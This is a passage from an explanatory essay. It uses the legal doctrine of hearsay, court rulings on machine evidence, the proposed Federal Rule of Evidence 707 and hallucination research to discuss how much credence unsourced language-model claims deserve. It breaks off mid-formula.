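# How Much to Trust AI Model Claims That Cannot Be Traced to a Source

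## What hearsay is, and how a model comes to make a claim without a source

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people often ask them factual questions. Many of the answers come without a source, and often nobody, including the company that built the model, can readily trace where they came from. Courts have long faced a similar problem when a witness repeats a statement by someone who is not there to be questioned. Lawyers call the repeated statement hearsay, and they have worked out in some detail why it is risky and when it deserves to be believed anyway.

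Take three claims that a model might make:

- (a) European powers signed the Peace of Westphalia, the treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War, in 1648.
- (b) A certain little-known researcher has the birth date April 9, 1961.
- (c) A patient with kidney disease should take no more than 1,000 milligrams of a certain drug per day.

The treaty date appears in many books and web pages, and an error in it would matter little to most readers. The birth date might appear on one obscure page, or on none. A wrong dose could injure someone, and the right dose may depend on how badly the patient's kidneys work. All three claims can look alike on the screen, each a short statement with a number in it.

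### How a model produces a claim

Developers collect text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Suppose a document contains the sentence "Diplomats signed the Peace of Westphalia in 1648." After processing the text up to "in", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make "1648" slightly more likely. The procedure repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

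Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, write the goal of this stage as a formula. For ordinary training it amounts to finding the parameters θ that maximize

Σᵢ log P(x⁽ⁱ⁾; θ)

where x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the text of document i and P is the probability that the model gives to that text. Nothing in the sum stands for who wrote a document or whether it is accurate. An encyclopedia entry and a forum post that both give 1648 push the parameters in much the same direction, and a careless page that gives 1649 pushes them in another. A byline or a web address inside the text is simply more text to predict. Each adjustment touches a great many parameters, later adjustments change the same parameters again, and no part of the procedure writes down which document moved which number. The developer may keep the documents, but the model holds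 no index to them.

Ordinary training includes no document identifiers, so Khalifa and colleagues tried adding them to teach a model to name its sources. They built 100,000 short documents out of facts about invented people, such as birth dates, and inserted an identifier into each one before training. A second round of training, on questions and answers, taught the model to give the identifier along with the answer. It did so with what they call reasonable success, even for documents left out of the second round. But developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence, and when the model could draw on all of them at once, it tied identifiers to facts from neighboring documents. The researchers had to stop it from drawing on those neighbors. They also had to repeat each document with its sentences shuffled, because models struggle to recall a fact that appeared in only one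 form during training.

A model answers a question in the same way. It takes the question as the text so far, computes probabilities for the next token, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. A *claim from the weights* is one produced this way, from what training left in the parameters, without looking up a document. The treaty date appeared in many training documents, which all made the same four digits more likely. The birth date may have appeared in one document or none, but the procedure is the same. After the words "was born on", the names of months are likely tokens, and after a month, a number, so the model produces a complete and specific date whether or not any document contained it. Developers also train models to admit ignorance in such cases, and the models sometimes do.

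Many products now search before they answer. In *retrieval*, software looks up documents, on the web or in a private collection, and gives their text to the model along with the question. The model still predicts one token at a time, but its predictions now depend on the documents as well as its weights. If the drug's official label is among them, the model can copy the dose limit from it, and the product can link to the label so the reader can open it. The link does not show where the claim came from, because, as Khalifa and colleagues point out, the model is not guaranteed to have relied on the retrieved text. Some systems produce the answer first and look for a supporting page afterwards.

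Other claims need no source because the reader can follow the reasoning. If the model adds that 500 milligrams every 12 hours comes to 1,000 milligrams a day, anyone can do the sum, so the model's reliability doesn't matter. The same is true of a mathematical proof that a reader or a proof-checking program can go through line by line. Dates and dose limits can't be checked this way. Reasoning alone can't show that the treaty dates from 1648 rather than 1649. That information has to come from someone who was there, either directly or through something they wrote.

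An *unsourced claim* is a statement of fact by a model for which the reader has no source to open and check. A claim can be unsourced in this sense even when a source was used, because a product may retrieve pages and fail to show them. A model with no access to any document can also produce a reference with an author, title and year, by the same token-by-token prediction that produced the claim. That reference is itself an unsourced claim until the reader finds the work and opens it.

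### The legal definition of hearsay

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern what evidence US federal courts may hear, and Rule 801 defines hearsay. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) reproduces the rule with the drafting committee's notes. A "statement" is anything a person says, writes or does in order to assert something, and the "declarant" is the person who made the statement. Hearsay is a statement that the declarant did not make while testifying at the current trial or hearing, and that a party offers "to prove the truth of the matter asserted." In April, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted an amendment, effective December 1, 2026, that concerns only the earlier statements of witnesses who do testify and does not change this definition.

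The facts of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Crawford v. Washington* (2004) make a good example. In August 1999 Michael Crawford stabbed a man named Kenneth Lee at Lee's apartment. At his trial for assault and attempted murder he claimed self-defense. His wife Sylvia had been present, but she did not testify, because the law of Washington State generally bars one spouse from testifying without the other's consent. The prosecution instead played the jury a tape of what she had told the police. Sylvia was the declarant. She had spoken in a police interview and not at the trial, and the prosecution offered her words to prove that the fight had gone as she described it, which made self-defense look doubtful. That is hearsay. (The state relied on one of the rule's many exceptions to get it in.)

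Whether a statement is hearsay depends as much on why a party offers it as on where the speaker made it. The legal publisher Nolo gives the example of a witness who says that on January 1 Bob said the Steelers, a football team, stink. If the only point is that Bob was alive on January 1, the report is not hearsay, since nobody has to trust Bob's opinion of the Steelers. The hearsay problem arises when the listener has to rely on the absent speaker to be right. A reader who has only a model's answer for the date of the Peace of Westphalia relies on the model in the same way.

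### Four dangers and three safeguards

Lawyers usually list four ways a speaker can mislead, which they call the *hearsay dangers*: faulty perception, faulty memory, ambiguity and insincerity. Roth, in *Machine Testimony* (2017), traces the list to a 1948 article by the evidence scholar Edmund Morgan, and says the name is a little misleading because the same weaknesses can affect any human testimony, in court or out. The committee behind the federal rules counted only perception, memory and narration, and regarded sincerity as an aspect of those three. A working paper for the drafters, the Advisory Committee on Evidence's *Memorandum No. 19*, turns these into questions. Did the witness perceive the event? Was the witness's present memory "constructed since the event"? Did the witness use words in their ordinary sense?

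Tribe (1974), in *Triangulating Hearsay*, used a triangle to show where each danger arises. The lower left corner, A, is the declarant's statement. The top, B, is the belief that the statement expresses, and the lower right corner, C, is the fact in the outside world. A juror who uses the statement to establish the fact must infer the belief from the statement (A to B), then the fact from the belief (B to C). The first inference can fail if the declarant was ambiguous or insincere. The second can fail even if the declarant was sincere, because their memory or perception may have been faulty. Bob's remark about the Steelers requires neither inference, since the listener concludes that he was alive directly from the fact that he spoke.

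Sylvia Crawford's statement raises doubts on both legs. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that she told the police she had "shut [her] eyes" during part of the fight and was "in shock", so her perception was doubtful. Her account contradicted an earlier one, which may point to a failing memory or a lack of candor. She was in custody and a potential suspect herself, and the police had told her that her release depended on how the investigation went. Her statement was also ambiguous, and two Washington courts disagreed about what she meant after reading the same transcript. The Court of Appeals took her to say that Lee grabbed for something only after the stabbing. The state's Supreme Court thought that she, like her husband, was unsure when Lee did so.

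The Anglo-American trial has three safeguards against these dangers. Ideally, a witness testifies under oath, in the presence of the judge or jury deciding the facts, and subject to cross-examination, which is questioning by the opposing side. In its notes, printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office edition, the drafting committee was lukewarm about the first two. It thought the oath was perhaps less effective than it used to be. Presence lets jurors watch the witness's manner, which lawyers have traditionally believed to be revealing, and it may be harder to lie about someone to their face. Cross-examination is the most important safeguard, but even here the committee wrote of a "belief, or perhaps hope" that it exposes errors of perception, memory and narration.

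The demand for these safeguards is old. At Sir Walter Raleigh's trial for treason in 1603, the court read the jury statements by Lord Cobham, his alleged accomplice. Raleigh argued that Cobham had lied to win the king's favor and asked the judges to produce him: "Call my accuser before my face." They refused, the jury convicted, and the court sentenced Raleigh to death. Dorf on Law's *The Out-Of-Court Brain* (2011) gives an everyday example of the same problem. Daniel repeats his sister-in-law's complaint about a lawn mower. The listener would like to ask her whether she used it correctly and how many times it broke down, and Daniel may not know. On this account, courts exclude hearsay mainly because the jury is badly placed to tell whether an absent speaker is wrong, and less because absent speakers are especially likely to be wrong.

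In *Crawford*, the Supreme Court held that the tape should not have been used at trial. It relied on the Sixth Amendment, which gives a criminal defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him, rather than on Rule 801. But part of its reasoning applies to anyone who must judge a statement without questioning the speaker. The trial court had found Sylvia's statement reliable, partly because she was an eyewitness. The Court of Appeals applied a nine-factor test and found it unreliable. The state's Supreme Court then found it reliable, solely because it matched her husband's account. The justices held that only confrontation could adequately test the reliability of testimony like this. A person with an unsourced claim and no one to cross-examine still has to judge by circumstances, and the case shows how much careful people can differ when they do.

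### Admissibility, weight and belief

Hearsay raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a court may hear the statement at all, how much the statement should count if the court does hear it, and what a private person who has heard it should believe.

A court either admits a statement or excludes it, and accuracy is only part of what decides which. The drafters of the federal rules agreed that nobody wants to exclude all hearsay, since imperfect evidence is often better than none. They considered abolishing the rule against it. They also considered letting judges weigh each statement on its merits, with procedural protections, but rejected this because it would give judges too much discretion and make rulings hard to predict and trials hard to prepare for. So they kept a general ban with set exceptions. Their concerns make sense for courts but hardly apply to someone reading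 a chatbot's answer at home, who has no opposing counsel to warn and no future litigants to treat consistently. That reader can weigh each claim on its merits.

Once a statement is admitted, the jury may believe it fully, partly or not at all, and lawyers argue over how much weight it deserves. Temple Law School's *Hearsay*, a piece of advice for trial lawyers, recommends using Tribe's triangle to argue that jurors should discount a statement. The lawyer goes through what jurors cannot know about the declarant's meaning, honesty, eyesight and memory. The same exercise works outside a courtroom, and it can leave a statement with a lot of weight or almost none.

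A private person has to decide how much *credence* to give a claim, meaning how strongly to believe it, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. A ban on hearsay would be absurd here because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* notes, much of what anyone knows about history, science and politics comes from the word of others. According to Harvard Wiki's *The Mystery of the Available Declarant*, the legal scholar Christopher Mueller thinks one of the strongest criticisms of the hearsay rule is that it excludes a kind of evidence people rely on every day. He still defends much of the rule because he thinks proof in court should differ from the way individuals settle facts for themselves.

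Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence*, illustrates the difference between legal and rational evidence with a story. A friend who is the police commissioner tells you in confidence that Wulky Wilkinsen is the city's crime kingpin. No court will imprison Wilkinsen on that statement, and Yudkowsky thinks the courts are right. If a commissioner's word were enough to convict, people would abuse that power, real crime bosses would take more care to stay anonymous, and over time more of the people in prison would be innocent. But you would still be foolish to insult Wilkinsen, because the commissioner's word is rational evidence even though it is not legal evidence. *Rational Evidence*, by Yudkowsky, Nesov and Pace, defines this broader category as any observation that is more or less likely if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. It gives hearsay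 as an example of something that can meet this definition without qualifying as legal evidence.

The same remark can justify caution without justifying a conviction. To use invented numbers, suppose that before the conversation you put the chance that Wilkinsen runs the city's crime at 1 in 1,000, and that the commissioner would be 500 times more likely to name him if he runs it than if he doesn't. The 500 is the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 999 by 500 gives 500 to 999, or a probability of about one third, which is high enough to be careful around him but far too low to convict him.

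A model's unsourced claim can be rational evidence in the same sense. If the model is much more likely to give 1648 as the treaty date when 1648 is correct than when it is not, the answer should make the reader more confident in that date. The birth date may not be evidence at all. If the model would have produced April 9, 1961 with the same probability whatever the researcher's real birthday, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader has learned nothing, however exact the date looks. The claim about the dose might have a fairly high likelihood ratio and still leave too much doubt for anyone to take the pills.

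Part of the reasoning behind the hearsay rule may apply to models, even though courts do not generally class machine output as hearsay. Sevier notes in *Testing Tribe's Triangle* that the makers of evidence law have wavered between two rationales for the rule, accurate verdicts and fair procedure. The fairness rationale applies to people like Raleigh, who have an accuser to face. The accuracy rationale is the one to test on models, by asking whether each of the four dangers has a counterpart in a system trained to predict text, whether questioning a model can serve any of the purposes of cross-examination, and whether the circumstances that lead courts to trust some hearsay can help identify trustworthy claims that a model makes from its weights.

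The analogy could most obviously fail at the top corner of Tribe's triangle, because it is not clear that a model has beliefs. Tribe considered a related objection in a footnote, where he wrote that a strict behaviorist might ignore the speaker's mind and ask only how often the fact holds when the statement is made. He doubted that this view was coherent, but pointed out that even someone who held it would want to know about the speaker's eyesight, use of language and tendency to lie, because these affect how often the statement and the fact occur together. A reader who thinks that a model has no beliefs has the same reason to find out how it arrived at its answer.

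## Deciding what kind of source a model is: witness, instrument or expert

How a reader should check a model's answer depends on what kind of source the model is. A thermometer only needs to be compared with an accurate one, whereas checking an eyewitness means considering their sincerity, eyesight and memory. An expert witness may not have seen the events at all, and a court mainly wants to know whether the expert's methods work. Judges and scholars have compared machines to all three, but they have not agreed on which comparison fits a language model.

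### The model as an instrument

US courts have mostly treated machine output like the reading on an instrument. They reason that only a person can be a declarant under Rule 801, so machine output is not a "statement" and cannot be hearsay.

In *United States v. Washington* (2007), technicians had tested the defendant's blood for alcohol and the drug PCP using a gas chromatograph, a machine that separates a sample into its chemical components. The defendant argued that the data were the technicians' hearsay. As Roth recounts, the federal appeals court disagreed, because the technicians knew only what the machine had printed out about the blood and could not have independently confirmed or denied that it contained drugs.

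*United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) comes closer to the case of a chatbot, because the machine's output was plainly an assertion. Border officers arrested the defendant in a remote area, and prosecutors charged him with illegally reentering the United States after deportation. He said he had been on the Mexican side of the border. One officer had taken a GPS reading and typed the coordinates into Google Earth, which put a labeled "tack" on the U.S. side of the map. The appeals court conceded that the tack would be "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it by hand. Because the program had placed it, the court treated it much like physical evidence and left its reliability to other rules. These include authentication, which requires a party to prove that an item is what the party claims it is, and judicial notice, which lets a judge accept certain facts without proof.

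In July 2025, a federal court in Tennessee applied the same reasoning to a system that used AI. Internet Cases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?* describes the case, *Malia LLC v. State Farm*, in which a policyholder sued its insurer for denying coverage. The insurer relied on a wind report from a system that combined storm models, AI, radar data and real-world observations. The policyholder called the report hearsay. The court replied that the federal appeals courts agree that machine-generated data cannot be hearsay, and cited an earlier ruling about logs of fax transmissions. State courts have not always taken this view. In 2008, Delaware's Supreme Court excluded driving estimates from the website MapQuest as hearsay.

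The federal rulings make good sense when a machine works from direct measurements. The chromatograph analyzed blood, the GPS device received satellite signals, and the storm report drew on radar. By contrast, when a model gives 1648 as the date of the Peace of Westphalia, the date came from statements by historians, editors and forum users in its training data, and a mistake by any of them could have entered the model in the same way. The answer still depends on human declarants, but nobody can tell who they were.

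Internet Cases doubts that the rulings let a litigant get around the hearsay rule by running a statement through a chatbot. If someone types in a story and the model rewrites it, a court would probably still treat the result as that person's statement. Output that comes only from internal rules or statistical patterns, without restating human assertions, might fall outside the hearsay rule. A claim from the model's weights fits neither description well, because it comes from statistical patterns, but those are patterns in what people have asserted.

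In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) compares two possible origins of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." One is a laboratory test with calibration standards, logs and later checks that can expose an error. The other is a model that has access only to text and produces the number because similar numbers are typical of such reports. The sentence means the same thing and could be true in both cases, but only the laboratory test's result depends on how much lead is in the sample.

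A reader can still treat a model as an instrument, as long as it is clear that the instrument measures, at best, what people have written. An answer of 1648 is good evidence that most texts give 1648. The reader has to decide separately whether the texts are right, which is easy for this date. For the little-known researcher's birthday, there may be no text to measure. An instrument also needs testing on cases like the one at hand, because good results on treaties may not carry over to obscure birthdays.

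### The model as a witness

Roth agrees that machine output falls outside the legal definition of hearsay, but thinks courts are wrong to treat all of it like a physical object. Once someone has shown that a bloodstained knife is the right one, jurors can look at it and draw their own conclusions. They cannot do the same with a claim, because its value depends on whether its source deserves belief. Roth argues that when the value of a machine's output depends on whether the machine deserves belief, the machine's credibility is at issue, just as a witness's would be.

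Roth calls the ways in which a machine can mislead *black box dangers*, by analogy with the hearsay dangers. The first is falsehood by design, in which the machine's programming, whether written by a person or learned by the machine, leads it to produce something false without any intention to lie. A model might invent the researcher's birthday for this reason if its training happened to reward confident answers. Inarticulateness is imprecise or ambiguous output, as when a model gives 1,000 milligrams as the daily limit without specifying how poor the patient's kidney function is. Analytical error is the machine's misinterpretation of its information. A model might merge two researchers who share a name and give one of them the other's date of birth. People can introduce these faults when they design a machine, feed it data or operate it, and some machines also wear out.

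Roth leaves memory loss off the list because he thinks machines do not suffer from it. That fits language models less well than the machines he was largely writing about in 2017, such as breath testers and programs that interpret DNA. Training can leave only a faint trace of a fact in a language model's weights, and later training can overwrite it. For someone who relies on the model's answer, this is much like relying on a witness with a bad memory.

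Some litigants, especially criminal defendants, have argued that the programmer is the real declarant of a machine's output. If courts accepted this, the output would be hearsay, and a party who wanted to use it would generally have to call the programmer to testify. Roth rejects the argument because designing a machine to observe and report events does not make someone a witness to them. Programmers often cannot predict what a complex program will do, and machine learning can arrive at solutions that no person would have found. Roth compares the programmer to an expert witness's PhD adviser, who bears some responsibility for how the expert thinks but is not the source of the expert's opinion. Jurors may sometimes need to hear from the programmer to judge the machine, but that does not make its output the programmer's statement. The argument is even weaker for a chatbot, because an engineer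 who helped train the model has probably never heard of the little-known researcher and has nothing to add about the birthday.

Roth also considers the objection that machines do not think. Roth argues that whether the law should test a machine's credibility depends on whether testing makes verdicts more accurate, and that courts can decide this without a theory of machine minds.

Even so, Roth does not want a hearsay rule for machines. The existing rule centers on the oath, physical confrontation and cross-examination, which lawmakers could not easily adapt to a machine. People turned to machine evidence largely because human witnesses are fallible, so a broad ban might exclude the better evidence. The rule is also unpopular even when applied to people, because it keeps out a lot of relevant evidence and its exceptions rest mostly on tradition.

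Roth would have courts test machines instead. Before trial, the opposing side could try different inputs, much as lawyers put hypothetical questions to a human expert, and inspect the source code where necessary. At trial, it could point to inconsistent outputs. Judges could warn jurors about machines that people tend to overrate and require corroboration for risky machines. In a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth argues more broadly that evidence law relies so heavily on cross-examination that it neglects sources whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose, such as machines and absent hearsay declarants.

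Testing also has limits. In *Machine Testimony*, Roth notes that validation studies often use ideal conditions, while investigators tend to use expert software on difficult cases, such as degraded DNA from several people. A DNA program might rarely include the wrong suspect and still misstate the strength of a match by orders of magnitude. Someone who relies on a model's published test scores runs a similar risk if the test questions were easier or better documented than their own.

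Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, is more optimistic about the hearsay rule. His forthcoming article, whose abstract Solum (2026) reproduces in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. To show the present gap, Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it. No evidence rule squarely prevents this, although the officer generally could not repeat the same conclusion from another person. Bellin would still admit some of what models produce, and he thinks the hearsay framework and its exceptions are surprisingly good at sorting it. The law blog Haub Advocacy questions this, because most of the exceptions assume a human speaker. For instance, courts admit an outcry made in shock on the theory that a startled person has no time to invent a story, a rationale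 that does not apply to a model.

### The model as an expert

The committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules has preferred to compare AI to an expert. Its chair, Furman (2026), writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI, since the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee thinks AI output raises much the same worries as an expert's opinion. Rule 702 already requires parties to show that an expert's methods are reliable, including when the expert uses AI. It does not clearly cover a party who offers AI output without an expert, perhaps through a technician who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works.

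The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025) reports that the committee that oversees all the federal rules voted on June 10, 2025, to publish a draft for comment. Under that draft, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if it would count as expert testimony coming from a witness. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) called it critical that such output meet the standards for a human expert.

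Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reported that lawyers were skeptical of the draft rule at a hearing on January 15, 2026, where five witnesses testified. A second hearing followed on January 29. Some critics thought there was no problem to solve yet. In testimony that U.S. Courts (2026) published for the first hearing, one witness had searched the case law and found no example of anyone trying to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

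A more worrying objection was that the rule would backfire. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) warned that it would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. The fear is that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would make the practice look normal. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes Roth's reply, from a letter of February 16: "On the contrary, the status quo already allows this." Roth seems right, because a party needs to show much less unless Rule 702 or something like it applies. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* explains that the College backed the rule because AI output often functions like expert testimony and parties could otherwise use it to get around the safeguards for human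 experts.

Most commenters also found "machine-generated" too broad, and Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions". They disagreed about whether a court should ever admit AI output without an expert to explain it. The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026, and in outline it now runs as follows:

- (a) If a party offers a product of AI without an expert witness, and Rule 702 would apply had a witness testified to it, the party must establish four things: that the evidence will help the judge or jury, that it has a basis in "sufficient facts or data", that "reliable principles and methods" produced it, and that it reflects a reliable application of them to the case.
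- (b) Ordinarily the party must provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" the court may accept other proof.
- (c) The party must give the other side reasonable notice.
- (d) The rule does not cover facts of which a court may take judicial notice.
- (e) "Artificial intelligence" means a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people define, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" that influence real or virtual environments.

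The draft note to the rule is more useful to a private reader than the rule itself, because it lists what to look for. Under the note, a court should ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. It should also ask whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined the system, and whether the other side knows enough about how it works. If nobody can explain the process, the court should usually find that the party offering the output has not shown the process to be reliable, though studies showing a low error rate can make up for the missing explanation.

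A chatbot's answer about the kidney patient's dose would do badly on this list. The patient does not know what the training data contained about people with the same degree of kidney disease, and asking again may produce a different number. Independent evaluators may well have tested the model on medical questions, which counts in its favor, but the patient would need to know how it did on dosing questions for people with damaged kidneys. A pharmacist might not be able to list everything they had read either, but could explain how kidney function affects the dose and would normally look the number up.

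As of December 2026, federal courts have no Rule 707, and no draft is out for comment. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided to have technologists and lawyers examine the rewritten draft before seeking the new round of comments it would need. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*, a digest of official notices, listed the committee's next meeting for October 15 in Boston. According to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice, the October symposium was to consider whether the rule was needed at all, along with a companion draft on deepfakes. The overseeing committee, which would have to approve any new draft for publication, next meets on January 5, 2027.

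Ontario may adopt such rules sooner. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes two draft rules for civil cases that the province's rules committee has sent to the attorney general. The first covers evidence that a party admits came from AI. A court may require the party to identify the system, its training data, the inputs and prompts, and evidence that it is valid and reliable. The second presumes that AI-generated material, including deepfakes, is inadmissible if a party did not disclose it as such. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, expected revised wording in November 2026.

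The Ontario drafters paid particular attention to prompts. Lauwers says that asking an AI to compare someone's productivity with that of their peers would produce materially different results from asking it to compare their *lack* of productivity. Because prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, the draft leaves disclosure to the judge's discretion, but Lauwers warns that a court may not admit the output of a prompt it has not seen. Someone who receives a chatbot's answer in a forwarded email or a screenshot, unlike the person who typed the question, often does not know what the prompt was and has to allow for the possibility that its wording produced the answer.

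### What philosophers disagree about

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything people tell one another, and they have long argued about when a listener may believe it. Suppose a visitor asks a stranger the way to the station. According to *anti-reductionism*, associated with Thomas Reid, the visitor may believe the stranger by default, unless there is reason for doubt. According to *reductionism*, associated with David Hume, the visitor needs positive evidence that the stranger is reliable, such as past experience of good directions from strangers. On this view, the justification for believing testimony reduces to other kinds, such as observation and inference.

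If a model's output is testimony, an anti-reductionist would start with a high credence in it and lower that only for a reason. With models there is nearly always a reason, because they are known to sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence. High credence might still be reasonable for the date of the Peace of Westphalia, but hardly for a researcher's birthday. It is also unclear whether models should get this default at all. If strangers deserve belief partly because they take responsibility for what they say and can be blamed when they are wrong, a model does not qualify. Reductionists would ask for a track record from the start. In practice the two camps differ little, since both have to find out how often models are right about the kind of question being asked.

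If a model is an instrument, credence in its answer should match its measured accuracy on similar questions. The difference from testimony may be small. Roth cites the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who held that knowledge from testimony is "closely related" to knowledge from instruments. The difficulty is deciding which questions are similar. Suppose a model is right on 98% of questions about famous treaties and 10% of questions about the birthdays of obscure people. On a test with equal numbers of both, it would score 54%. A reader who gave every answer a credence of 0.54 would be far too doubtful about the treaties and far too trusting about the birthdays.

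A more skeptical view treats the chatbot as a prop in a game of make-believe. Children in a wood may agree that the tree stumps are bears, and a user may similarly go along with the idea that the chatbot is a speaker who knows things. Someone has told the user when the treaty was signed, but only within the game. This view fits Ruyant's (2026) conclusion, as Reynolds summarizes it, that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic output and not the world. Taken strictly, the view means that a reader should give the claim no credence merely because the model "said so".

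The output can still be useful evidence, with a high likelihood ratio, even if the model asserts nothing. People usually give 1648 as the date of the Peace of Westphalia because historians have studied the documents, so a model that produces what people usually write will tend to produce the right year.

On a fourth view, the output is derivative testimony, meaning the model passes on a mixed and reworded version of what people have told one another. I find this view the most helpful of the four for judging a particular claim, because it explains why some claims a model makes from its weights deserve much more trust than others.

 

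Reynolds gives a similar account of models that have only text to go on. Such a model inherits the effects of corrections people made before training, such as historians catching each other's mistakes about a treaty, if those effects survived training. Readers should therefore trust a claim more the greater the number of people who wrote about the fact independently and had reason to get it right. That number is high for the treaty date and may be zero for the birthday.

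The dose falls somewhere in between, and it can also change after training. Reynolds points out that such a change cannot affect the model's weights. If the manufacturer lowers the limit from 1,000 milligrams to 500 next month, a model answering from its weights will still tend to give 1,000, no matter how many careful people vouched for the old number. Retrieval can supply the new label, but without it a reader should give less credence to any claim about something that may have changed since training.

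## Why unsourced claims go wrong, and how often

A claim from a model's weights can be false because the facts changed after training, as when a dose limit is revised. The four hearsay dangers help to sort the other causes, because each weakness of a human speaker has a rough counterpart in how a model learns and answers. Researchers understand some of these counterparts much better than others. A mathematical argument predicts how often faulty memory should make a model wrong, while the evidence on ambiguity consists mostly of examples.

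### Perception

Unlike Sylvia Crawford, who was at the fight but shut her eyes during part of it, a language model was not present at any of the events it describes, so it inherits the mistakes of the people who wrote about them.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, list inherited mistakes among the causes of false output, under the programmers' phrase "garbage in, garbage out". The texts that developers train on often contain many factual errors, and the *base model*, which is what the first stage of training produces, may repeat them. In a second stage, *post-training*, developers adjust the base model with example answers, ratings and automatically graded tasks. This removes some inherited errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But those are errors that somebody has noticed. If the only page about the little-known researcher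 gets the birthday wrong, probably nobody has corrected the page or the model. (Falsehoods that many pages repeat are a separate problem, since repetition is also what makes the treaty date reliable.)

A model can give outdated answers about changes made shortly before its *training cutoff*, the date at which its training text stops, as well as about later changes. Suppose the training text contains 480 older pages that give a dose limit of 1,000 milligrams, and 20 recent pages that all give a new limit of 500. If a question doesn't hint at a date, a model whose answers match the proportions in this text will give the old limit about 96% of the time. The new limit will become the usual answer only after people have written about it for some time and a developer has trained a new model on that writing.

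The only thing a model receives directly is the text of the question, and even that can reach it in a distorted form. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked several chatbots how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, and some answers were as high as 6 and 7. This is probably because models process text as tokens, so the word arrives in pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which do not show the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Mistakes like this are fairly harmless because the reader can see the word and count the letters.

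### Memory

Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but the real date is in autumn. They then asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT placed the dissertation at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, DeepSeek at Harvard in 2005 and Llama at MIT in 2007, each under a different title. All three got the title and year wrong.

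In *The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law*, the lawyers Sohn and Buckley (2026) compare such answers to human memory. People unknowingly fill gaps in their memories with what usually happens in similar situations. Sohn and Buckley conclude that courts should be as suspicious of a witness's memory as they are of a chatbot. The parallel is loose, though, because a witness normally has some real event to start from, whereas a model that was never trained on the birthday has only the general pattern that birthdays follow.

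*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that base models make errors of this kind at or above a minimum rate, which depends on the share of facts in their training text that are rare. The 2025 paper extends the result to cases where a model is asked a question and can answer "I don't know".

Suppose a model's training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Einstein's birthday might account for thousands of the rest. If one of the 100 million statements is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text no longer contains that person's birthday. If people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as texts mention them, a new question is much like the removed statement, so about 20% of questions will be about someone whose birthday was not in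 the training text. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

A birthday follows no pattern that would let the model work it out from a person's name or job. A guess has 1 chance in 365 of being right, so a model that always answers will get nearly all of that 20% wrong. Kalai and colleagues call the share of training examples that concern a once-only fact the singleton rate, *sr*. They prove that a base model's error rate, *err*, satisfies the following with a probability of at least 99%:

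err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

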